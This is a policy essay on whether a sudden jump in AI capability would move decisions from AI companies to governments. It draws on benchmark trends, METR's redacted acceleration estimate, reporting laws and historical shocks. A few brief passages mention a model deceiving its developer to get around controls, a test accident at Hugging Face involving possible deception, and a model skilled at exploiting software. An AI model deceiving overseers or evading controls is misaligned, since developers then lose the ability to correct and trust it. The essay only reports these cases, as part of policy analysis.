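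Biologists went through a similar process in the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year scientists met at Asilomar in California to draw up safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none of them. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines but generally did.

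The precedent suggests that early self-restraint can head off legislation and leave specialists in charge. But the guidelines had force because the government paid for most of the research, whereas investors and customers pay for most AI development. Federal contracts could give the government similar leverage over labs that depend on them. Officials have already tried to use contracts this way against Anthropic, but they wanted the company to remove its limits.

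## Whether people outside the companies would notice a jump

The three forecasts first disagree over whether a jump would be a public event at all.

### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden advances. It started with likely examples, such as the cotton gin, and collected records for 38 trends, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If somebody reaches 800 five years later, the result is 95 years early, because a rise of 200 would normally take 100 years.

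The researchers counted every result that came at least ten years early. Because some of the records were sparse or erratic, they also judged whether each result clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| | At least 10 years early | At least 100 years early | At least 100 years early, and a clear break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with such a jump (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

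These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. They call the result a loose upper bound and expect the data to contain many small errors.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher fits to past data. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that fits British warships better. Such choices can also hide a jump. A commenter on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to people who explain away the suddenness of nuclear weapons by choosing whichever metric and time window suit their story.

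The ten clearest cases show that the size of a jump is a poor guide to how many people notice it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that people celebrated in the streets when the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858. The cable failed after about a month, and ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a far more important advance. For about a thousand years, explosives had been between half and twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful. But when the US Army tested the first nuclear weapon in New Mexico in July 1945, it told reporters that an ammunition store had exploded. The public learned the truth three weeks later, after Hiroshima.

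### What outsiders can measure

The best-known public measure of AI progress, the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, a model would have to beat the trend by about 140 points to reach AI Impacts' minimum of ten years' progress. AI Impacts found no jump that large in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks. Its study shows that enormous jumps are possible but gives no estimate for jumps worth one or two years of progress, which could matter a great deal politically.

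Recent steps on the index have been much smaller. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead, it scored 166 points, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Its two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had by then raised Astra's score to 169, so the record rose by five points, or about four months of progress.

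A combined score can also hide an uneven advance. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. If a model suddenly became far better at one dangerous skill, its combined score might barely rise.

METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic used data that the public doesn't have. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress in one. This was more a speedup than a capability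 jump, because the gains were steady and put the company only about a year ahead of the old trend.

The result depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may reveal little about more complicated work.

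Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it could not publish its main reasons.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report described AI's effect on the company's research differently. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

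*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the difference mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy set the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

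Even specialists disagree about what the public data show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who looked only at released models could interpret the data as a single step at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that this interpretation is untenable once Anthropic's internal models are included.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger argues that the public index already shows Anthropic's progress speeding up in late 2025. But OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same change later. If so, AI need not have caused the acceleration, and there is less reason to expect it to continue. METR's redacted evidence might answer this objection, but legislators would have to trust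 METR's account of it.

Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz endorses. METR made that easier by listing the kinds of evidence it could not describe, because a committee has to know what to ask for.

### Why steady progress hides a jump from users

A sudden gain stands out less in AI than in a technology that improves slowly, because AI users expect every new model to be better than the last. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months and the trend is 14 points a year, so each release normally gains a little over 2 points. A model that gained 9 would be almost six months ahead of schedule, and Epoch's analysts would notice within days. Someone who uses AI to tidy up emails probably would not, because the previous model already did that well.

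People with harder tasks may not notice a jump either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested these two models, which lead its index, and four others on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A manager who still has to correct the work might see little difference between a record-breaking model and the one before it.

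Users can also see a jump when the underlying trend is steady. Aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole distance at about four times the speed of the best liner. AI agents could cross a similar threshold. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time finishes the whole job correctly about 36% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time per step succeeds about 82% of the time. Those four extra points of reliability would turn an annoying agent into a useful one, and its users might well call that a breakthrough.

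Many people first noticed how capable AI had become when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models for months, but a free chat window let anyone try one. The public therefore reacts to the models it can use, and companies decide which models to release and when.

### What happens before a release

Labs use their strongest models before releasing them, so they often warn about progress that neither the public nor the government can see, as Axios notes. People outside the labs now learn of an advance in stages. Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may see it first, although METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Government testers and selected customers may see it next, if the lab invites them. Everyone else usually has to wait for the launch or an announcement.

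Impressive results attract customers, investors and staff, so a lab has reason to announce a jump. But details help competitors, so it will probably publish what a model has achieved without explaining how. Outsiders would then know about the jump but be unable to tell whether another was coming.

The Hugging Face accident of July 2026 involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out in Fortune that the public knew of the accident only because the two companies chose to disclose it (Toner, 2026). No existing policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell the public, or even a government body. The White House expects safety tests before a model's release, but these don't cover what a lab does with the model before then.

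Several laws do require reports, mostly about harm.

| Law | What a company must report | Would it reveal a harmless jump? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Perhaps to state officials, who keep the reports confidential |
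| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; models whose training passes a set amount of computation | The Commission would learn the model's size, but not necessarily its abilities |
| US securities law | Information that matters to investors, once a company sells shares to the public | Only if it affects the business enough |

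California's definition of a critical incident shows why Toner could say that no rule applied. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the accident began in a test, so a company could easily have argued that it did not have to report it. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and that the deception rule might therefore have applied.

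Securities law, which is meant to protect investors, may also help the public learn of a jump. Days before METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Such disclosures are public, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But companies make them when they have shares to sell, and write them for readers interested in profits.

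Under Toner's main proposal, regulators would learn of a jump sooner because they would run the usual pre-release tests on the best model inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Over time, governments could add resident examiners, like those who work inside large banks, and rules for reporting accidents. Quarterly tests could still miss a jump for up to three months, and they would help legislators only if somebody shared the results with them.

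### DeepSeek R1 and the October mathematics results

Public reaction follows the size of an advance only loosely. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, so R1 did not advance the frontier. Investors were most alarmed by DeepSeek's claim that the final training run for the underlying model had cost only about $5.6 million, but the company had published that figure in December.

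Even so, within a week DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on American iPhones. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Members of Congress introduced bills to cut technological ties with China and to ban the app from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority blocked it. These measures targeted one foreign supplier and left American labs in charge of what to train and release. The alarm about China also strengthened the labs' case for building faster.

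On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model that the public could not use. There were 372 results, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

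Mathematicians recognised the advance at once. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told The New York Times that a person who had done this would win "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in the subject (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal, but that hardly reduces the scale of the advance.

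The press treated the release mainly as a story about mathematics. *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* (Gonzalez, 2026) focused on what it meant for the discipline, and *How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo) focused on mathematicians' anxiety about their work. Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have proposed anything in response. Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force the same month, but months of safety accidents and public warnings are a much better explanation for it than the proofs are.

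The October results were a visible jump, since experts outside OpenAI recognised it within two days. But they gave most people nothing to try, and no share price collapsed because of them. Judging a proof takes years of training, whereas anyone could open DeepSeek's app and compare it with ChatGPT. DeepSeek also came from a rival country, so politicians had a familiar way to describe it.

The silence may have other explanations. Members of Congress were campaigning for the midterm elections in early November, and AI news was so frequent that one more breakthrough may not have seemed worth a statement. Still, AI was a much bigger political issue in October 2026 than in January 2025, which should have made a reaction more likely.

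METR's November estimate drew more attention than the proofs did. AP (2026) reported it the same day, and Representative Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement the next day. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, considered the estimate more important news about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack. The estimate concerned the speed of AI development, which politicians were already arguing about, so they could see why it mattered without understanding the benchmarks.

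The evidence on who would notice a jump favours the forecast that the companies would go on deciding. They usually know first, they choose when to tell others, and no law makes them announce a harmless jump. Security officials are the next best placed to notice, especially if the new ability is useful for hacking and its maker tells them about it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Legislators and voters would probably hear last, and the October results suggest that hearing about a jump may not be enough to make them act.

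## Who gained authority after earlier shocks

The forecasts differ on whether a jump noticed outside the labs would change who decides about AI and, if so, which institution would gain authority. Earlier shocks offer some evidence, but the famous ones are a misleading sample, so it is safer to start with studies that count every event of a certain kind.

### Counting the shocks that led nowhere

In *After Disaster*, Birkland measured attention to each American disaster by press coverage and congressional testimony. He looked at how both related to the damage and to the groups already working on the problem.

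More damaging disasters usually drew more attention, but what people discussed depended on who was ready to speak. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers brought Congress ideas for sturdier buildings and better research. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so hearings on them focused on relief money.

Oil spills produced the clearest change. Congress had argued since the mid-1970s about who should pay for them, and was deadlocked partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later and left states free to set stricter rules. Legislators are now also arguing over whether federal law should override California's and New York's AI laws, and a shock could settle that in the states' favour too.

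Nuclear accidents were harder to interpret. Three Mile Island killed nobody, so opponents of nuclear power called it a narrow escape while the industry said the safety systems had worked.

Internationally, there is even less sign that disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether floods, storms and other natural disasters led 85 countries to prepare better for the next one. Under a UN framework, governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures from 1 to 5. Between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, ratings did not improve more in countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative.

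Individual countries still varied a lot. Chile's average rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly moved, although both had suffered roughly three times their usual number of disaster deaths. Self-ratings are also an imperfect measure, because governments may have graded themselves more harshly after a flood showed officials what was missing.

Mass shootings are closer to the AI case because they start a fight over rules that organised interests oppose. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that one shooting leads to a 15% rise in gun bills introduced in that state over the next year. Poliquin explains that their data cover more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 laws across all 50 states from 1990 to 2014. But in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled in the year after a shooting.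 Shootings had no significant effect on laws that tightened them. A rise in AI bills after a jump would therefore be weak evidence of which side was going to win.

Individual legislators rarely change their positions either. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used voting records from 2011 to 2022 to place 264 California legislators on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more support for gun control. After a shooting in a legislator's district, the score changed by an average of −0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to +0.11. Adding five states brought the total to 1,864 legislators and 28 shootings, and the average effect was still indistinguishable from zero. Some individual shootings seemed to move votes, some toward gun control and others away from it.

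Most of the California legislators whom the researchers interviewed remembered it differently, saying the shooting in their district had changed what they did. One Republican also recalled the party warning that every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars at the next election. After a jump in AI capability, politicians may sincerely say it changed their minds and still vote as before.

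These counts probably understate what a new kind of shock can do. Americans had argued about guns for decades, and both parties had settled positions before each shooting, but fewer politicians have fixed positions on AI.

### One accident, many countries

Another way to avoid picking convenient examples is to follow one shock through many countries. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Television stations around the world showed the explosions live. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, although the radiation is not thought to have killed anyone.

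Six years after the Fukushima accident, most countries with nuclear power had the same nuclear policy as before, according to *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), a country-by-country review by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The table gives some of the responses.

| Country | Policy before the accident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gradual closure of all reactors | Closed eight at once and set a 2022 deadline for the other nine |
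| Belgium | Gradual closure of all reactors | Dropped a ten-year extension for the three oldest |
| Italy | Possible return to nuclear power | Voters rejected it in a referendum |
| Japan | Nuclear power to supply up to half of electricity | Cut the target to 20–22%; had restarted only five reactors by the end of 2016 |
| China | Rapid expansion | Froze approvals until late 2012, then cut its 2020 target from 80 to 58 gigawatts |
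| United States | Support for nuclear power | Required safety upgrades |

Countries that were already leaving nuclear power left faster, and most of those committed to it stayed committed. The NEA also thinks that cheap natural gas, weak electricity demand and cautious investors affected nuclear plans more than the accident did.

Germany's government had agreed with the power companies in 2000 to close all reactors, so its decision to do so after the 2011 Fukushima accident was less sudden than it looks. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives in late 2010 and reversed itself within days of the accident. Uekoetter (2012) describes the 2011 decision as the final step in "a long farewell". The companies still had some rights. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that some companies deserved compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

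In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) used news reports, surveys, legislation and newspaper editorials to study 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest two hypotheses for others to test. A shock is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches public opinion and has major political allies, and protest is more likely where campaigners can build on old arguments and existing organisations. By this standard, Americans who want limits on AI have public opinion and some prominent politicians on their side, but they lack a movement with decades of practice like Germany's anti-nuclear movement.

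Public opinion shifted in many countries where policy did not. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* draws on a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. Support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Japan and in those that were building reactors. Policy changes tracked distance less closely. Kim and Chung compared Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and found that policy changed most in Taiwan. They attribute the differences to how complicated the economic interests were and whether the dispute reached national politics.

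Public influence can be brief, as it was in Japan. In the summer of 2012 the government held a national debate on nuclear power. According to *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015), this was the first time public participation had influenced the direction of policy there, but the influence ended with a change of government. The independent nuclear regulator that Japan set up that September survived, and power companies still needed its approval to restart a reactor.

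If AI follows the pattern after Fukushima, a jump in AI capability would speed up whatever each government was already doing. In the United States, that would mean more testing by agreement with the labs and more state laws on safety reporting, but the companies would still make the main decisions.

### Why famous cases mislead

Studies that count many shocks seldom show who gained authority. Histories of individual shocks are better for that, but they are a poor guide to how often authority moves or why. Suppose somebody had a proposal ready in 80 of 100 shocks, and one shock in five led to a new law whether or not a proposal was ready. Of the 20 new laws, 16 would have had a proposal waiting. A historian who studied only those 20 laws might conclude that preparation was the key to success, even though it had made no difference.

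Five American cases come up often in arguments about technology, and people remember most of them for what followed. The atomic bomb, Sputnik and recombinant DNA were capability jumps, while thalidomide and Three Mile Island were accidents.

### The atomic bomb

Until August 1945 the US Army ran the secret project that built the atomic bomb, under the president's authority. *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* quotes President Truman's statement announcing the bomb, in which he promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power.

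Security officials had every advantage the first forecast predicts. They had known about the bomb for years and had a draft law ready. The War Department's advisers had begun writing it before Hiroshima, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It became the May-Johnson bill, which Truman endorsed on October 3, 1945, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. The bill would have let military officers hold the top posts in a new commission. The House committee in charge planned a single day of hearings.

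Scientists who had worked on the bomb then came to Washington to oppose the bill. They set up an office with one secretary and won the support of groups as different as the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters. The committee added a second day of hearings, and Truman eventually withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December. After months of dispute, both houses passed it, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

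The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved authority over atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also promised compensation to private owners whose nuclear material the government took. The armed forces got a liaison committee. If the committee objected to a commission action, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

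Congress had put civilians in charge, but it also let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the commission kept almost the whole stockpile under Truman, and that the military held nearly all of it from the Eisenhower administration onward.

The case resembles AI only loosely, because the government had paid for the bomb and no rival companies were deciding whether to build one. The scientists' campaign is a closer parallel to the AI employees who have asked Washington for limits. It also suggests that security officials can lose once a debate becomes public, even with a head start and a finished bill. Until then, they and the president had made every important decision, including whether to use the bomb.

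### Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. At the time, the armed services ran America's rocket programmes, including a small scientific satellite project.

Polls in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) suggest that Sputnik did not cause the national panic people often describe. Gallup found that only about half of Americans were surprised. In another survey, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. The social psychologist Donald Michael told the seminar that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials had overestimated public concern because they judged it by the amount of news coverage.

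Soon after Sputnik's launch, Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-range rockets, according to American Heritage, but people can believe a rival is ahead without panicking. Public concern may not have fully developed until two months after the launch, as Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, says in *Sputnik Moments*. By then the Soviets had put a dog into orbit and the first American attempt to launch a satellite had failed. Launius adds that security officials had expected something like Sputnik.

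After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower tried to calm the public, telling reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". His officials saw an advantage in the launch because it had set a precedent for flying satellites over other countries. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, saw an issue that could help the country, the Democrats and his own career. According to NASA's history of the period, he began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch. Rocket engineers were also lobbying, and the historian Erik Conway says in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* that they had to drag politicians' attention to space.

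The administration had no space agency ready, so it built NASA around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had done research on flight since 1915. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on July 29, 1958, less than ten months after Sputnik. NASA took charge of civilian space activities, and the Pentagon kept military ones.

After Sputnik, Congress acted quickly on an alarm that most voters seem hardly to have felt. This matters for the second forecast, because legislators might respond to a jump without waiting for voters if they believe voters are worried. But Congress responded by spending more and building faster. No company lost the right to decide anything, and the aerospace firms gained customers. Sputnik is a better guide to how Washington would react to a sudden Chinese lead in AI than to a jump by an American lab.

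### Thalidomide

In 1960 an American drug company largely decided for itself whether to sell a new medicine. A 1938 law required it to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug was safe, but not that it worked, and the company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Reform had been stuck in Congress for four years when a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, which led Congress to pass the law.

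The Merrell company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had about 17 known cases, although Merrell had supplied samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

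Few Americans knew about Kelsey's role until The Washington Post reported it on July 15, 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his opponents had weakened his bill. After the story appeared, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10. The law required companies to show that a drug was effective and to wait for the FDA to approve it.

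The thalidomide scandal explains the law's timing better than its content. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so a rule requiring drugs to be effective would not have stopped it. That rule came from the debate Kefauver had already started, though most of his proposals for lowering drug prices did not make it into the law.

Thalidomide was largely a near miss for Americans, and Leicht expects the public to overlook near misses. Americans noticed this one because other countries had suffered the full disaster and newspapers could print photographs of the children harmed by the drug. An AI accident abroad might have the same effect in Washington.

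Thalidomide is the closest of the five cases to AI because rival private companies made the products and decided when to release them. The law gave the FDA the final say over testing and release, while companies went on choosing which drugs to develop. But the FDA already had staff, expertise and a legal role in approving drugs. CAISI, the centre that tests AI models for the US government, has no power to block a release, so Congress would have to do more to create similar oversight of AI.

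### Recombinant DNA

The scientists who called for a pause in 1974 were reacting to a capability jump. A year earlier, biologists had found a practical way to join genes from different organisms and copy them inside bacteria. The technique had harmed nobody, but some of the scientists involved worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the call.

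Nobody had a proposal ready when the pause in recombinant DNA research began, so the scientists developed the rules themselves, first at Asilomar and then on an NIH advisory committee. Authority moved from individual laboratories to the agency that funded them, but experts kept most of the influence. The NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onward as experiments continued without accidents.

One city gave residents some of the authority that experts had held. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. After months of questioning scientists, the panel recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council turned the panel's advice into a local law in February 1977.

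Some AI researchers have warned about their own field before a catastrophe, as scientists working on recombinant DNA did in 1974. But a professor who paused for a year risked losing a discovery to a colleague, while a frontier lab that pauses risks losing customers and investors. There was also hardly any industry to restrain in 1974. Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, started in 1976, and the rules did not cover private firms, which now make most decisions about AI.

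### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area. Studies have found no clear effect on public health.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already decided which reactors could operate, and power companies ran them. In October 1979, a presidential commission recommended replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five but gave their chairman more power through a plan he sent to Congress the following March. The House rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits, but the regulator issued no full-power operating licences for more than a year and required many changes to equipment and training.

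Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, U.S. power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to supervise themselves. The institute inspects plants and compares their performance. Companies had a strong reason to take part, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them, and the federal regulator could impose stricter rules if they supervised themselves poorly.

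AI labs have the first of these reasons to supervise one another, but no federal regulator backs their voluntary accord. Most power companies were also local monopolies, so they lost little by helping another plant operate safely, while a frontier lab that shares what it has learned may help a competitor. The accident didn't cause the nuclear industry's decline. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974, and the biggest change in who regulated them also came in 1974, before the accident.

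### Where the authority went

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Who decided before | Was a proposal ready? | Who decided after | Time taken | Likeness to AI built by rival companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (capability jump) | Army and president | Yes, but a later bill beat it | Civilian commission and president | 12 months to a law | Weak: the government owned the project |
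| Sputnik (capability jump) | Armed services and president | No bill, but an agency to build on | NASA and the Pentagon | 10 months to a law | Weak: a rival state made the jump |
| Thalidomide (accident) | Drug companies, with limited FDA checks | Yes, in Congress | FDA for testing and release; companies for development | 3 months from the news story | Strong: rival companies sold the products |
| Recombinant DNA (capability jump) | Scientists and their universities | No | NIH, for research it funded | 23 months from the call for a pause | Partial: researchers raised the alarm, but there was almost no industry |
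| Three Mile Island (accident) | Regulator and power companies | No agreed one | The same regulator and companies | About a year to Carter's plan | Partial: private companies, but already under licence |

Government did not take decisions from competing private companies after any of the three capability jumps, because such companies were not making those decisions. Among these cases, it did so only after thalidomide, when there were visible victims, a bill in Congress and a regulator that could do the job. A jump that harmed nobody would supply none of these. Congress had several AI bills by December 2026, so the victims and the regulator would still be missing.

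In three of the cases, Congress passed the law that changed who decided, but each time it gave the everyday decisions to an executive agency, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. The agency's independence from the president therefore matters a great deal. Atomic energy commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The president can remove the head of an ordinary department at any time and for any reason.

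Security officials ended up with less authority than the first forecast would suggest. They lost formal control of atomic energy and had to share authority over space with a civilian agency. Both decisions were made in peacetime, under presidents who were willing to accept civilian control. A jump in AI capability during a war or an acute crisis with China might lead to a different outcome.

Even the faster of these changes would be slow compared with AI development. Congress took ten or twelve months to act after Sputnik and the atomic bomb, and labs could release several new generations of models in that time.

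Evidence from earlier shocks favours the forecast that companies would keep making the decisions about AI, at least after a jump that harms nobody, because most shocks change little and the rest tend to speed up existing plans. If a jump came with an accident and identifiable victims, the thalidomide case suggests that legislatures would be more likely to gain authority than security officials.

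## What the Mythos announcement changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and decided not to release it to the public. The case is a more direct test of the three forecasts than the atomic bomb or thalidomide, because a private company in a competitive industry disclosed an advance that had harmed nobody, and everyone else had to respond. The forecasts differ on which institution would act first after such a disclosure, and how far it would go.

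### What Anthropic disclosed

On April 7 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for using it to repair software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranks the model above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, mistakes in a program that let an attacker break in. In a few weeks Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, nearly all without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

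Most of this evidence came from Anthropic itself. Outsiders could examine the flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. A hash does not reveal what the document says, but it changes if anyone alters a word. Once Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written those details down by April 7. This check cannot show how much help the model had.

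It is less clear how far ahead of the trend Mythos was. It did much better than Anthropic's previous best model on a public hacking benchmark, but the announcement did not include a trend to compare that gain with. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities by May 5. If a rival could catch up in four weeks, Mythos was probably not years ahead of the field, unless both companies had jumped at about the same time.

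Anthropic alone decided which organisations would first get the model, a powerful hacking tool, and no American law gave anyone else a say. It chose eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its competitor Google, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before other models had the same skills, and hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could block the most dangerous requests.

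### From the announcement to an executive order

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government before the announcement, and some partners had already used the model for weeks. On June 30, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order, so that work began around April 21, two weeks after the announcement.

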